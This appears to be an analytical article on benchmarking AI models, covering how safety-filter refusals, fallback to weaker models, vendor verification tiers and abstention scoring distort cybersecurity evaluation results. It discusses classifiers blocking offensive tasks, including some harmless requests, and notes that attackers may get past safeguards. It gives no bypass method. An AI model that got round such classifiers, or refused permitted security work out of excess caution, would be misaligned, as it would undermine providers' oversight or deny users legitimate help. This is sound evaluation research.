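In a hands-on task, the tester can also check whether the model attempted anything. On the offensive test in this study, Claude Fable 5 made no tool calls, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made an average of 1.4 per run, compared with 20.6 for the older GPT-5.5. Fable's 117 runs cost $1.64 in total. This check doesn't require a list of phrases, but a lost connection can look like a refusal. It also misses a model that explores the target for twenty steps and declines at the last one, and it doesn't work for multiple-choice questions,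 where the whole attempt may be one letter.

The testing software may not draw attention to any of this. UK AI Security Institute's *Fallbacks* explains that Inspect by default sends a blocked run on to scoring, where it typically gets a zero. Testers can turn on an option that raises an error instead, but the first such error stops the entire evaluation unless they also set Inspect to continue after errors. The option responds only to the provider's code, so it does not catch refusals in ordinary text. It is safest to count the codes first, search the remaining responses for refusal phrases, and then read the flagged responses and any runs with little or no activity.

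### The same models on attack and defence

Kassianik and colleagues gave the models two tests. Cybench has 39 capture-the-flag challenges from security competitions. Each model could use a command line and Python, and tried each challenge three times, for 117 runs. In BOTS v1, a defensive exercise from the software company Splunk, the model searches security logs to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Each model tried the 31 scored questions three times, for 93 runs. The BOTS score is the share of 10,300 available points earned, with deductions for hints, rather than the share of questions answered correctly.

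| Model | Cybench refusals (of 117) | Cybench score | BOTS refusals (of 93) | BOTS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 0 | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 0 | 83.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 2 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 0 | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 0 | 91.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0.0% | 5 | 88.4% |

The Cybench scores count refusals as failures. Fable 5 scored 0% because the provider's filter stopped every run before the first command, and Kassianik and colleagues say that this score is not evidence of zero capability. Anthropic similarly reported at the model's launch that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive tasks.

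The BOTS scores cannot replace the missing Cybench results. Investigating an attack is a different skill from carrying one out, and BOTS v1 is an old, public dataset that the models may have been trained on. Given only the questions and no tools, GPT-5.6 Sol still earned 50.5% of the points, and Fable 5 earned 14.6%.

### Leaving the refusals out

Dropping refusals to correct the Cybench scores can be misleading. It raises Sol's success rate from 9.4% to 100%, because Sol solved 11 of its 117 runs and the other 106 ended in a refusal. Among runs without a refusal, Terra solved 77 of 78 (98.7%), Luna solved 93 of 107 (86.9%), and GPT-5.5 solved all 110. Fable 5 has no rate because all of its runs ended in a refusal.

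These figures can't replace the headline scores, because the runs without a refusal are not a random sample of the test. Refusals probably depend on the content of the challenge. Suppose a model can solve 13 easy challenges and none of 26 hard ones, and a filter blocks the hard ones because they involve more elaborate attacks. The model succeeds in 100% of the remaining runs, although it can solve only a third of the challenges. Sol's 11 runs could come from as few as four of the 39 challenges, because it tried each one three times. GPT-5.5's 110 runs must cover at least 37, so the two perfect rates are based on very different numbers of challenges.

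The counting rule also introduces bias. On Cybench, Kassianik and colleagues counted refusals only among failed runs. If a filter intervened but the model still found the flag, the run counted as a success, not a refusal. Dropping refusals therefore removes only failures, which can raise the success rate but not lower it.

When refusals are excluded from the success rate, an imprecise refusal detector can raise the rate even if the model never refuses. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 runs, and 20 of its 50 failures end with a message like "I was unable to find the flag". If the detector classifies those messages as refusals, the success rate rises from 50% to 50/80, or 62.5%. Something similar may have happened with GPT-5.5, since all seven of its failed runs count as refusals. The published counts don't show whether it solves everything it attempts or whether some of the seven were ordinary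 failures with apologetic wording.

On BOTS, the researchers counted every run with a flagged turn as a refusal, whatever its result. Fable 5 answered correctly in 95.7% of its 93 runs. Five runs had a refusal but only four ended in a wrong answer, so at least one run with a refusal still ended in a correct answer. The Cybench rule would not have counted such a run as a refusal. The difference between 5 of 93 and 117 of 117 is far too large for the counting rule to explain, but the rule alone might explain a smaller difference between two tests.

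Without the refusals, Sol's score could have been anywhere from its current 9.4%, if it had failed all 106 refused runs, to 100%, if it had solved them all. The Cybench data alone cannot narrow that range.

### What changed after verification

OpenAI vets people and organisations that do security work, and says that approved defenders get fewer refusals from its classifiers. The researchers tested the three GPT-5.6 models between July 9 and July 13, 2026. Their account passed the first tier of OpenAI's vetting around July 20, and they repeated both tests on July 23.

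| Model | Cybench before | Cybench after | BOTS before | BOTS after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 85.5% | 92.1% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 72.6% | 83.7% | 71.2% |

Sol's Cybench score rose by 78 points. Fewer refusals are by far the most likely reason, although Kassianik and colleagues give no refusal counts for the later runs and do not attribute the change to verification. Something else probably changed too, because all three models lost 12 to 14 points on BOTS, where none of them had refused anything, and Luna also did worse on Cybench. The researchers mention changes in the provider's systems as one possibility.

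The later Cybench scores are also 13 to 14 points below the rates for runs without a refusal (100%, 98.7% and 86.9%), which is consistent with those rates being too high. But the BOTS scores fell by about as much, so the comparison is inconclusive.

OpenAI's overview of Trusted Access for Cyber now describes two tiers of approval, Daybreak Blue for defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks on systems such as the customer's own. With GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's current flagship, Blue approval does not affect refusals. Red approval reduces them, but only if the request turns the program on.

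The default access setting has also changed. With older models, a request that omits the setting gets the highest tier the project is approved for. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, the same request gets the standard refusals. A tester who reruns an old script on a newer model could therefore see more refusals and attribute them to the model, when the cause is the missing setting.

### What the model can do and what a user will get

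Whether a refusal should count as a failure depends on what the test is for. If the test is meant to measure what the model can do, a refusal is a missing observation and should not be scored as a wrong answer. No calculation can fill in the missing result, so the tester needs access to a version that refuses less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, including those for cybersecurity, but Anthropic gives it only to approved organisations. A tester without that access should report Fable 5's offensive ability as not measured.

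The September 2026 audit is closer to this purpose, since Berriche and colleagues ran it with the providers' filters off so that requests would not fail merely for mentioning cybersecurity and the results would be easier to reproduce. A model can still refuse because of its training when the filters are off. The audit counted responses without an answer as wrong, so any such refusals would have lowered the scores.

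The other purpose is to find out what a particular user will get. A security team that receives a refusal on 106 of 117 tasks can't use the ability the model has but withholds, so for that team 9.4% is the right figure. For this purpose, the tester should leave the filters on, count refusals as failures, and use the same provider, type of account and settings as the user. Kassianik and colleagues followed the same reasoning when six of MiniMax M3's Cybench runs failed because of connection and service errors. They counted these runs as failures because they wanted to measure the model and its provider together.

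A score of this kind goes out of date quickly. Sol scored 9.4% on an unverified account in early July, and two weeks later that score no longer applied to the same researchers. The audit's scores may overstate how well the same models would perform for a company that keeps the filters on.

People who assess the risk of misuse need to know what the model can do, because an attacker may get around its safeguards. Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make a model fully resistant to such attempts. A score of 0% that comes entirely from a filter shows that the filter worked on those 117 runs, but not what the model would do for someone who got past it.

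Question format also affects how often models refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models almost never refused in multiple-choice form but refused some of the same questions in open form. Their multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on the questions they refused in open form as on the others. A multiple-choice test can therefore measure what such a model knows, but the low refusal rate on the test doesn't predict how often the model will refuse users who ask in their own words.

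### When a weaker model answers instead

Some services pass a blocked request to another model. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that if the model's classifiers flag a cybersecurity request, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. The company admitted that the classifiers sometimes catch harmless requests, and said the switch affects under 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all users, so a security test is likely to trigger the switch much more often. On its help page, which covers the Fable models up to the current 5.2, Anthropic tells users to expect a high rate of switching on cybersecurity requests.

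The switch is on by default in Anthropic's apps and off by default in its API, so the same question may get an answer from Opus in the app and a refusal in a test script. If Kassianik and colleagues had turned the switch on, Opus 4.8 would have taken over the blocked Cybench requests. "Fable 5" might then have scored close to Opus's own score of 76% without solving any challenges itself.

When only some requests go to the weaker model, the score is a weighted average of the two models' accuracies on the questions they answer. Suppose a filter diverts 60% of the questions. The stronger model gets 95% of the remaining questions right, and the weaker model gets 70% of the diverted ones right. The score is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%, which is neither model's accuracy. It fairly describes what a customer receives, provided that the tester names both models.

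According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, some independent testers tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others measured the service as users would experience it, including refusals and substitutions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, took the second approach and labelled its result as Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. It recorded substitutions in about 8% of tasks on its general index, mostly on science questions.

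Testers may not notice when a provider substitutes another model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company could reroute security-related requests from GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first, only an alpha version of OpenAI's command-line tool displayed a message when this happened. Someone testing through another program at that time could have published GPT-5.2's answers as those of GPT-5.3-Codex.

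With Anthropic's models, the response includes the name of the model that wrote it, and Inspect logs each substitution. Testers should check these records rather than count refusals, because after a conversation switches to Opus, Anthropic's service can send its later requests directly to Opus for about an hour without a new refusal. In a capture-the-flag run with twenty or more steps, one blocked command near the start could result in Opus handling almost all of them.

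## Allowing and scoring "I don't know"

A model may also decline to answer because it does not know, or because it finds no correct option. Scoring by ordinary accuracy discourages this, because a blind guess on a four-option question earns 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

Suppose two models with the same knowledge take a test of 100 four-option questions. Each answers 60 of them with high confidence, getting 50 right and 10 wrong, and can only guess at the other 40. The first model abstains on those 40, so its accuracy over all 100 questions is 50%. The second picks letters at random and gets about 10 of the 40 right, which raises its accuracy to about 60%.

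In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best choice on any test that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They argue that these incentives help explain why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence, since developers tune models to do well on such tests.

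### Scoring rules and their break-even points

With c and n as before, let w be the number of wrong answers, a the number of abstentions and k the number of options per question. If there are no refusals or invalid outputs, n = c + w + a. The common rules give the two models these scores:

| Rule | Formula | Cautious model | Guesser | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero for abstaining | c/n | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0% |
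| Penalty of 1 | (c − w)/n | 0.40 | 0.20 | 50% |
| Penalty of 3 | (c − 3w)/n | 0.20 | −0.60 | 75% |
| Correction for guessing | (c − w/(k − 1))/n | 0.47 | 0.47 | 25% |
| +4, −1, 0 | (4c − w)/n | 1.90 | 2.00 | 20% |
| c@1 | (c + a × c/n)/n | 0.70 | 0.60 | 36% (cautious model) |

The last column gives the confidence at which answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Suppose a rule gives r points for a right answer, deducts p for a wrong one and gives zero for abstaining. If an answer has probability q of being right, its expected score is rq − p(1 − q). Answering therefore scores better on average than abstaining when q is above p/(r + p).

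The classical correction for guessing sets the penalty at 1/(k − 1), or one third of a point with four options, so a blind guess gains nothing on average and the two models tie. A partly informed guess still raises the expected score, because a model that can rule out one option has a one in three chance of being right and gains a ninth of a point on average. The correction also treats every wrong answer as a failed guess, even the 10 confident mistakes in the example, so both models score 47 rather than 50.

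The larger the penalty for a wrong answer, the more confident a model must be for answering to be worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold t, telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and setting the penalty at t/(1 − t). A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and 90% gives a penalty of 9. (For 75%, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) They point out that several national exams have penalised wrong answers and told candidates about the penalty.

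Testers can choose whether to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that no single model can be best when the penalty is unstated, because the right level of caution depends on information the model isn't given. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that answer questions from retrieved documents, deliberately hid its penalty of 4 to measure how cautious the products are as sold, rather than how well they follow scoring instructions. Stating the penalty suits a tester who can write the instructions for the final system, but a buyer who can't is better served by hiding it.

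The size of the reward matters as much as the size of the penalty. If a right answer scores +4, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining 0, answering is better than abstaining on average whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. A blind guess among four options scores 4 × 0.25 − 1 × 0.75 = +0.25 points on average, so guessing is still better than abstaining despite the penalty. Among ten options, a blind guess scores 4 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.9 = −0.5 points on average, so abstaining is better.

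Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, objected that a penalty of 1 for wrong answers ranks systems exactly as if each unanswered question had earned half a point, whatever the system's ability. Their c@1 measure instead gives each unanswered question a score equal to the system's own accuracy over all questions, so the tester has no penalty to choose. Under c@1, the cautious model gets 50 points for its correct answers and 40 × 0.5 = 20 for its abstentions, for a total of 70 out of 100.

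Peñas and Rodrigo considered setting the credit for unanswered questions to the accuracy over answered ones instead, but a system could then score 100% by answering one easy question and skipping the rest. A vulnerability detector that abstains on nearly all code could benefit in the same way. With c@1, one right answer and 99 abstentions score about 2%. In a 2009 competition with 500 questions, two systems got 237 and 236 right. The first left 107 unanswered and got 156 wrong, while the second answered everything and got 264 wrong. Both had an accuracy of 0.47, but their c@1 scores were 0.58 and 0.47.

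The break-even point of c@1 depends on how well the model is doing. Replacing an abstention with a right answer adds a point and raises the credit for the remaining abstentions, while a wrong answer loses that question's credit. Answering therefore raises the expected score when the model's confidence is above c/(n + a − 1). This threshold is 50/139, or 36%, for the cautious model, so it is right not to guess blindly. A weaker model with 20 right answers and 40 abstentions has a threshold of 14%, so blind guessing would raise its expected score. A tester can't state the threshold in the prompt because it depends on the final result.

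Only real abstentions should count towards a. If the tester includes empty responses and other invalid outputs, c@1 gives a model credit for them.

### When no listed option is correct

A model that knows the answer should still decline if the answer isn't among the options. Kim and Jung (2026) tested this in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* with ten-option mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. They removed the correct option and let the model either choose one of the other nine or write "ABSTAIN". The prompt included the +4, −1, 0 rule, although no answer could earn the 4 points. In the main setting, it also included the sentence "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN."

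The method works only if removing one option really leaves no correct answer. In one question about 15 toucans and 60 parrots, the key was the ratio 1:04, but 15:60 was also on the list. Kim and Jung dropped 72 questions with a possible second answer and 47 with errors in the key, which left 1,118. Each model also answered the original questions three times. This let the researchers pick out the questions that a model reliably solved, so that a wrong choice on them was unlikely to come from ignorance. Six of the nine models in the main comparison were:

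| Model | Accuracy with the correct option present | Abstention after its removal | Wrong option chosen on reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 88.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 85.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 79.3% | 19.4% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 96.2% | 90.1% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 89.0% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 47.8% | 45.5% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5-mini differ by less than one percentage point in accuracy but by more than six in abstention rate. Accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide to whether a model will reject a bad set of options. Qwen3-8B's 89.0% abstention rate is inflated because it counts only the 76.9% of responses that were finished and readable. As a share of all attempts, its abstention rate is about 68%.

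Two of GPT-5-mini's responses show how a model can reach the right answer and still choose a wrong option. In one, it correctly calculated a sum as about 1.582 and chose 1.618 as the closest option. In the other, it noted that the right answer, 3, was not among the choices, assumed that a related problem was intended, and chose 6, as a person who suspected a misprint might.

Changing the penalty made little difference. With penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% of the questions it reliably solved. But with a reward of 4, answering is worthwhile above 11%, 20% and 33% confidence, respectively. A model that is 40% sure of its choice should therefore answer under all three penalties, so the result does not prove that models ignore penalties. RiskEval, an earlier study that Kim and Jung cite, provides better evidence because it found that models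 often failed to abstain even when the penalty was high.

The wording of the instruction had a much larger effect. These are the shares of reliably solved questions on which three of the models chose a wrong option:

| Instruction | GPT-5-mini | Gemini-3.0-Flash | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only, with abstention allowed | 23.5% | 31.2% | 41.1% |
| Abstain if unsure | 21.5% | 32.5% | 48.2% |
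| Abstain if no choice is correct | 12.8% | 9.1% | 27.6% |

Telling a model to abstain if unsure barely helped, and it made GPT-4.1-mini worse. Some models also abstained less when they had less room to reason. When the prompt asked for only the answer, as many security tests do, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's abstention rate fell from 83.8% to 18.4%, while GPT-5-mini's fell by only a percentage point.

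Kim and Jung ran a smaller check on 340 four-option questions from several subjects. GPT-5-mini got 94.0% of the originals right but abstained on only 53.5% after the removal. The scoring rule may explain part of this drop. With three options left, a blind guess has a higher expected score than abstaining if the model thinks there is more than a 60% chance that one of them is correct, whereas with nine left it never does.

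### Base models and aligned models

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, that's not an option*, tested whether training makes models too obedient to reject a bad question. They compared base models with aligned versions, which are trained further on human preferences. They gave the models simple sums with two wrong answers, such as 0 + 0 with the options 1 and 4, and told them to respond only with A or B. A response succeeded if it said that neither option was right or gave the correct sum.

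The success rate was 99% for the base version of Qwen2-Math-7B and 16% for the aligned version. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 41% and 0%. But alignment doesn't always lower the success rate. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% as a base model to 12% after training on instructions, then rose to 100% after alignment. A warning that the answer might not be listed raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate from 0.1% to 99%, but GPT-4o's only from 0% to 0.9%.

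These results are weaker evidence about judgment than they appear, because the prompt offered no way to abstain and a model that chose A or B was following the instruction. A base model that wrote the correct sum had ignored the instruction, perhaps because it had not been trained to follow instructions. When Góral and colleagues removed the instruction from the prompt, the success rate rose. People have the same difficulty. Of 50 volunteers who answered 27 normal questions and 3 with no correct option, 14 failed to spot any of the three. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

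Both studies used mostly mathematics and general knowledge questions, with some medical questions in the second, and neither tested security. Kim and Jung warn that behaviour may differ where answers are less sharply defined, which is often true of security questions. For example, whether a measure counts as risk reduction or risk avoidance can depend on the definition used.

### Abstention in security benchmarks

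At least two security benchmarks let the model decline to answer. Zibaeirad and Vieira's test on Linux kernel code accepts −1 as an abstention. SECURE's multiple-choice prompt includes the sentence "If you do not know the answer, return X". Bhusal and colleagues score its 2,036 multiple-choice questions by plain accuracy, so an X scores no higher than a wrong answer. An extractor that searches only for letters from A to D would also record each X as an invalid output.

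A separate SECURE task, VOOD, rewards abstention. It reuses the benchmark's 466 true-or-false statements, which concern vulnerabilities published in 2024, but withholds the official records. None of the seven models tested had seen these vulnerabilities in training, so the correct response was to decline to answer. ChatGPT-4 scored 87.9% and ChatGPT-3.5 scored 8.4%, although the two were only about 6 points apart on each multiple-choice task. Most errors came from agreeing with the statement.

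The VOOD task is now outdated, however. A current model's training data may well cover those vulnerabilities, and if the model correctly answers "True", the task marks it wrong. Reusing the idea requires vulnerabilities published after the training cutoff of every model tested.

### Whether to offer the option

To compare models' knowledge, the simplest design offers no "I don't know" option and tells every model to give its best guess when unsure. All the models then have the same incentive, and the tester can compare their scores with the chance level. Without that instruction, a model that tends to abstain scores lower than one that guesses.

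Abstention is worth offering when the model will advise people who may act on a wrong answer. The tester can then base the penalty on the harm a wrong answer could do. If one wrong severity rating does as much harm as three right ones do good, the penalty is 3 and the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

The prompt should state the scoring rule and give each reason for abstaining its own code, such as U for "I am not sure" and N for "no option is correct". Kim and Jung's results suggest that the prompt should explain N in a separate sentence. Separate codes also help with the analysis, because an N on a question whose answer key is correct is a mistaken judgment rather than an admission of ignorance. Including a few questions with the correct option removed would show whether the model uses N when it should.

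A tester who wants both kinds of score can ask for a best guess alongside each abstention, as the 2009 competition allowed. The guess shows whether the system was right to abstain. The tester can also ask for an answer and a confidence figure every time, and apply the threshold afterwards. When Bhusal and colleagues asked two models for such figures on security questions, accuracy was lowest where the stated confidence was lowest. ChatGPT-4 gave consistently higher figures than Llama3-70B, so the same threshold may be stricter for one model than another.

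Scores from tests that allow "I don't know" are not comparable with scores from tests that don't, even for the same model and questions. The cautious model from the opening example scores 50% if the prompt allows "I don't know" and about 60% if it requires a letter, so a developer could raise the score by about 10 points by deleting one sentence from the prompt.

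## Whether missing answers count in the accuracy figure

Refusals, abstentions and invalid outputs all leave questions without a valid answer, and the tester has to decide whether to count those questions in the accuracy figure. This decision can move a score from nearly 0% to 100%. On CTIBench's task of matching vulnerabilities to weakness types, the extractor found a weakness number in only 2 of Gemma-4's 1,000 responses, and both numbers were right. Berriche and colleagues report an accuracy of 100.0% over valid answers, which is how CTIBench's released program counts, and 0.2% over all questions.

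Of the other 998 responses, 945 contained text but no weakness number (one repeated the number 262594 over and over), and 53 were empty, so a better extractor could not have recovered answers from them. When the auditors asked the same questions again under their common procedure, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

The 100.0% is a very weak statistic because it rests on only two answers, both right. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 34% to 100% by the Wilson method, which the auditors use elsewhere. That interval also assumes that the two questions are a random sample of the thousand, and they probably aren't. The 0.2% has a much narrower interval, from about 0.05% to 0.7%, but it measures how often this run produced a usable answer. Neither denominator gives a useful accuracy figure for a run this broken, so the tester has to fix it and ask the questions again.

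Most runs are not this bad, and for those the tester has a real choice about whether to include missing answers in the denominator. Of the eight benchmarks in the audit, only MMLU computer security has documentation that specifies which denominator to use.

### Four ways to treat a missing answer

As before, n is the number of questions attempted, v the number of valid answers, c the number of correct ones and k the number of options, so n − v answers are missing. The last column shows the result of each policy for the example from the start, a test of 200 four-option questions with 150 valid answers, 120 of them correct.

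| Policy | Formula | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | c/n | How often did the model deliver a readable, correct answer? | 60% |
| Drop | c/v | How often was the model right when it gave an answer? | 80% |
| Credit at chance level | (c + (n − v)/k)/n | What would the score be if a random guess replaced each missing answer? | 66% |
| Report bounds | c/n to (c + n − v)/n | What scores are possible, whatever the missing answers would have been? | 60% to 85% |

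The figures c/n and c/v describe what happened without any assumptions. But readers usually take an accuracy figure as an estimate of the model's knowledge, and under each policy that estimate depends on an assumption about the missing answers. Counting them as wrong means assuming that the model would have got all of those questions wrong. Dropping them means assuming that it would have been right as often as on the questions it did answer. Giving chance credit means assuming that it had no knowledge relevant to the missing questions but would have guessed.

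The bounds assume that the extractor read the valid answers correctly, but they assume nothing about the missing ones. The lower bound counts every missing answer as wrong and the upper bound counts every one as right, so the gap between them equals the share of missing answers. For Gemma-4 on the weakness task, the bounds are 0.2% and 100%, so the run revealed very little about the model's accuracy.

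### Two models that change places

The choice of policy can also change which of two models scores higher. On CTIBench's 2,500 multiple-choice questions, the audit reports 66.1% accuracy over valid answers and 24.7% over all questions for Llama-3.3, compared with 32.9% and 27.8% for Foundation-Sec. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the coverage, or share of questions with a valid answer, which was about 37% for Llama-3.3 and 84% for Foundation-Sec. The rows for chance credit and bounds below are calculated from these published percentages, and the other rows come directly from the audit.

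| Policy | Llama-3.3 | Foundation-Sec | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop | 66.1% | 32.9% | Llama-3.3 |
| Count as wrong | 24.7% | 27.8% | Foundation-Sec |
| Credit at 25% | about 40% | about 32% | Llama-3.3 |
| Bounds | about 25% to 87% | about 28% to 43% | Undecided |
| Repaired run | 65.6% | 56.4% | Llama-3.3 |

If both models would have answered the same share of their missing questions correctly, Llama-3.3 overtakes Foundation-Sec once that share exceeds about 7%. Blind guessing would have reached 25%. The c/n ranking, which puts Foundation-Sec ahead of Llama-3.3, shows which model delivered more readable, correct answers in this run, but it is a poor guide to which one knows more about threat intelligence.

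The bounds overlap, so these responses alone cannot determine which model is more accurate. In the repaired run, Llama-3.3 leads by 9 points, compared with 33 when counting only the valid answers in the original run.

Foundation-Sec's repaired score of 56.4% is also well above its upper bound of 43%. This is possible because the bounds hold the valid answers fixed, while the repaired run used new responses and a different grader. Some answers originally marked wrong must have been replaced by ones marked right. The original extractor may have read letters that the model had not chosen, or the original procedure may have led the model to choose badly. The bounds show how much the missing answers could have lowered the score, but they don't account for faults in the answers that the extractor accepted.

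### Which figure came closer to the repaired score

The audit allows a wider check of the assumptions behind c/n and c/v. Berriche and colleagues list 19 combinations of model and task in which the two figures differ by more than five points, and they publish a repaired score for each. In all 19, accuracy over valid answers (c/v) was closer to the repaired score than accuracy over all questions (c/n).

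That sounds like a strong case for dropping missing answers, but the size of the errors tells against relying on it. In 10 of the 19 cases, c/v came within 3.5 points of the repaired score, and in 2 more it was about 6 points off. In the other 7, it missed by more than 20. Here are some examples from both groups:

| Model and task | c/v | c/n | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Nemotron, SECURE attack techniques | 91.1% | 8.6% | 91.0% |
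| Foundation-Sec, SECURE weaknesses | 82.8% | 43.4% | 83.4% |
| GPT-OSS, CTIBench multiple choice | 70.2% | 60.4% | 69.3% |
| Gemma-4, SECURE weaknesses | 42.9% | 0.6% | 92.3% |
| Gemma-4, CTIBench multiple choice | 52.9% | 12.9% | 74.4% |
| Primus-Merged, CTIBench multiple choice | 17.6% | 0.2% | 45.0% |

Some of the large errors come from small samples. Gemma-4's 42.9% on SECURE works out at 6 correct answers out of 14. But its 52.9% on CTIBench is based on roughly 600 valid answers, and Foundation-Sec's 32.9% is based on about 2,100, so small samples don't explain why those figures are misleading. Whatever stopped the models from giving readable answers to some questions may also have made their answers to others less accurate.

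Accuracy over valid answers (c/v) can also match the repaired accuracy by luck. On SECURE's true-or-false statements, Foundation-Sec scored 77.8% over valid answers and 81.1% after repair, but the first figure comes from only 9 valid answers, 7 of them right, and has a confidence interval from 45% to 94%. A tester who has only the original run cannot tell whether its c/v is a good estimate.

### The case for counting missing answers as wrong

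The main arguments for c/n are that it keeps the comparison fair by giving every model the same denominator, and that it prevents models from raising their accuracy by skipping difficult questions. For both reasons, *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, counts refusals, unreadable answers and missing outputs as incorrect.

The audit's common procedure also uses c/n, which Berriche and colleagues list as one of four choices that have a defensible alternative. Using one rule throughout avoids meaningless comparisons. Under the original procedures, for example, Gemma-4 scored 100.0% on CTIBench's weakness task and 9.5% on SecEval, but only the SecEval figure counted all questions. After repair, it scored lower on the CTIBench task (70.9%) than on SecEval (78.3%).

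Dividing correct answers by all questions (c/n) mixes knowledge with the ability to follow a format, and the result depends heavily on the extractor. Kim and Jung count unreadable responses as wrong when they measure ordinary accuracy. GPT-4.1-nano scored 78.1% with an extractor that tolerates small variations in format and 47.0% with one that doesn't. Even with the tolerant extractor, about 12% of its responses had no readable answer, and excluding them would have raised its accuracy to about 89%.

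Recalculating accuracy without the missing answers can show whether counting them as errors affects a study's conclusions. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a dataset for sorting documents into 16 categories, scores unreadable responses as errors. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave unreadable responses for 9 of 38,377 documents and Mistral 7B for 2,771. The study therefore repeated every comparison between its three prompts using only the documents that had readable answers under all three. Mistral's accuracy rose by about three points on each prompt, but the order of the prompts stayed the same.

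Comparing models only on the questions that all of them answered is a useful refinement of dropping missing answers, because every model is then scored on the same questions. But it can leave very few questions, and one model that fails to answer most of the test removes those questions for all the others.

### The case for dropping them

Dropping missing answers is reasonable when there are hardly any. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* excludes responses without a readable answer, but only 71 of 102,048 were excluded, so this could change overall accuracy by at most 0.07 points. On a short test, even a few can matter. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models on Australian clinical policy, also excludes unreadable replies, but it calculates that counting three of them as wrong would lower Claude Fable 5's score of 82.2% by 1.2 points and Claude Sonnet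 5.5's score of 74.3% by 0.6 points.

Some measures only make sense over valid answers. When Kim and Jung removed the correct option and measured how often models abstained, they excluded unreadable responses, although they had counted them as wrong when computing accuracy. A response with no readable choice is neither an abstention nor a wrong option, and counting it as either would distort the abstention rate. A study can use both policies if it reports the denominator for each figure.

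Dropping missing answers distorts accuracy when the reason they are missing is related to the question. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026), a statistical analysis of Humanity's Last Exam, found that content filters, failed runs and rate limits caused most of the missing answers. The study kept only the 29 of 37 models with at least 95% coverage and counted their remaining gaps, 0.73% of the results analysed, as wrong. Dropping missing answers also distorts accuracy on security tests when a filter blocks mainly the questions about attacks.

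### The case for chance credit

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave each invalid output on a four-option question 0.25 points, the expected score of a random guess. They were testing whether models could find the right answer without seeing the question, which required unusual prompts. One prompt showed only the four options, and another showed the question with four blank options. Some models replied with a letter that wasn't an option, such as E. The researchers argued that marking these outputs wrong would penalize models for confusion that the prompts had probably caused.

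Chance credit suited that study because its central question was whether models did better than guessing. If a model fails to understand a prompt and scores zero, its accuracy falls below chance, which could hide a real effect on the questions it did understand. Balepur and colleagues also considered it valid to score missing answers as zero, and they reported every experiment under both policies, with the same conclusions. In 100 of 108 combinations of prompt, model and dataset, more than 95% of outputs were valid, so the two policies differed by at most 1.25 percentage points.

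With many missing answers, chance credit can make a broken run look like a weak but working model. Foundation-Sec gave only 9 readable answers to SECURE's 466 true-or-false statements, and half a point for each of the others would bring its score to about 50%, the same as guessing. Chance credit can also give a model more points for not answering than it would earn by answering. Primus-Merged was right on 17.6% of its few valid answers to CTIBench's multiple-choice questions, yet 0.25 points for each missing one would raise its total to about 25%. On tasks without a short list of options, such as choosing among hundreds of weakness types, chance credit has almost no effect because each missing answer earns close to zero, so the result is practically c/n.

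### The case for bounds

Bounds are useful for checking whether a conclusion survives the worst case. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of whether earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's yes-or-no judgments, 5,965 of 84,088 responses (7.1%) were unreadable. The failures were unevenly spread, with 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The study gave every unreadable response the answer that would most strengthen the effect, then the answer that would most weaken it. The effect kept the same direction in both cases, but its size remained uncertain.

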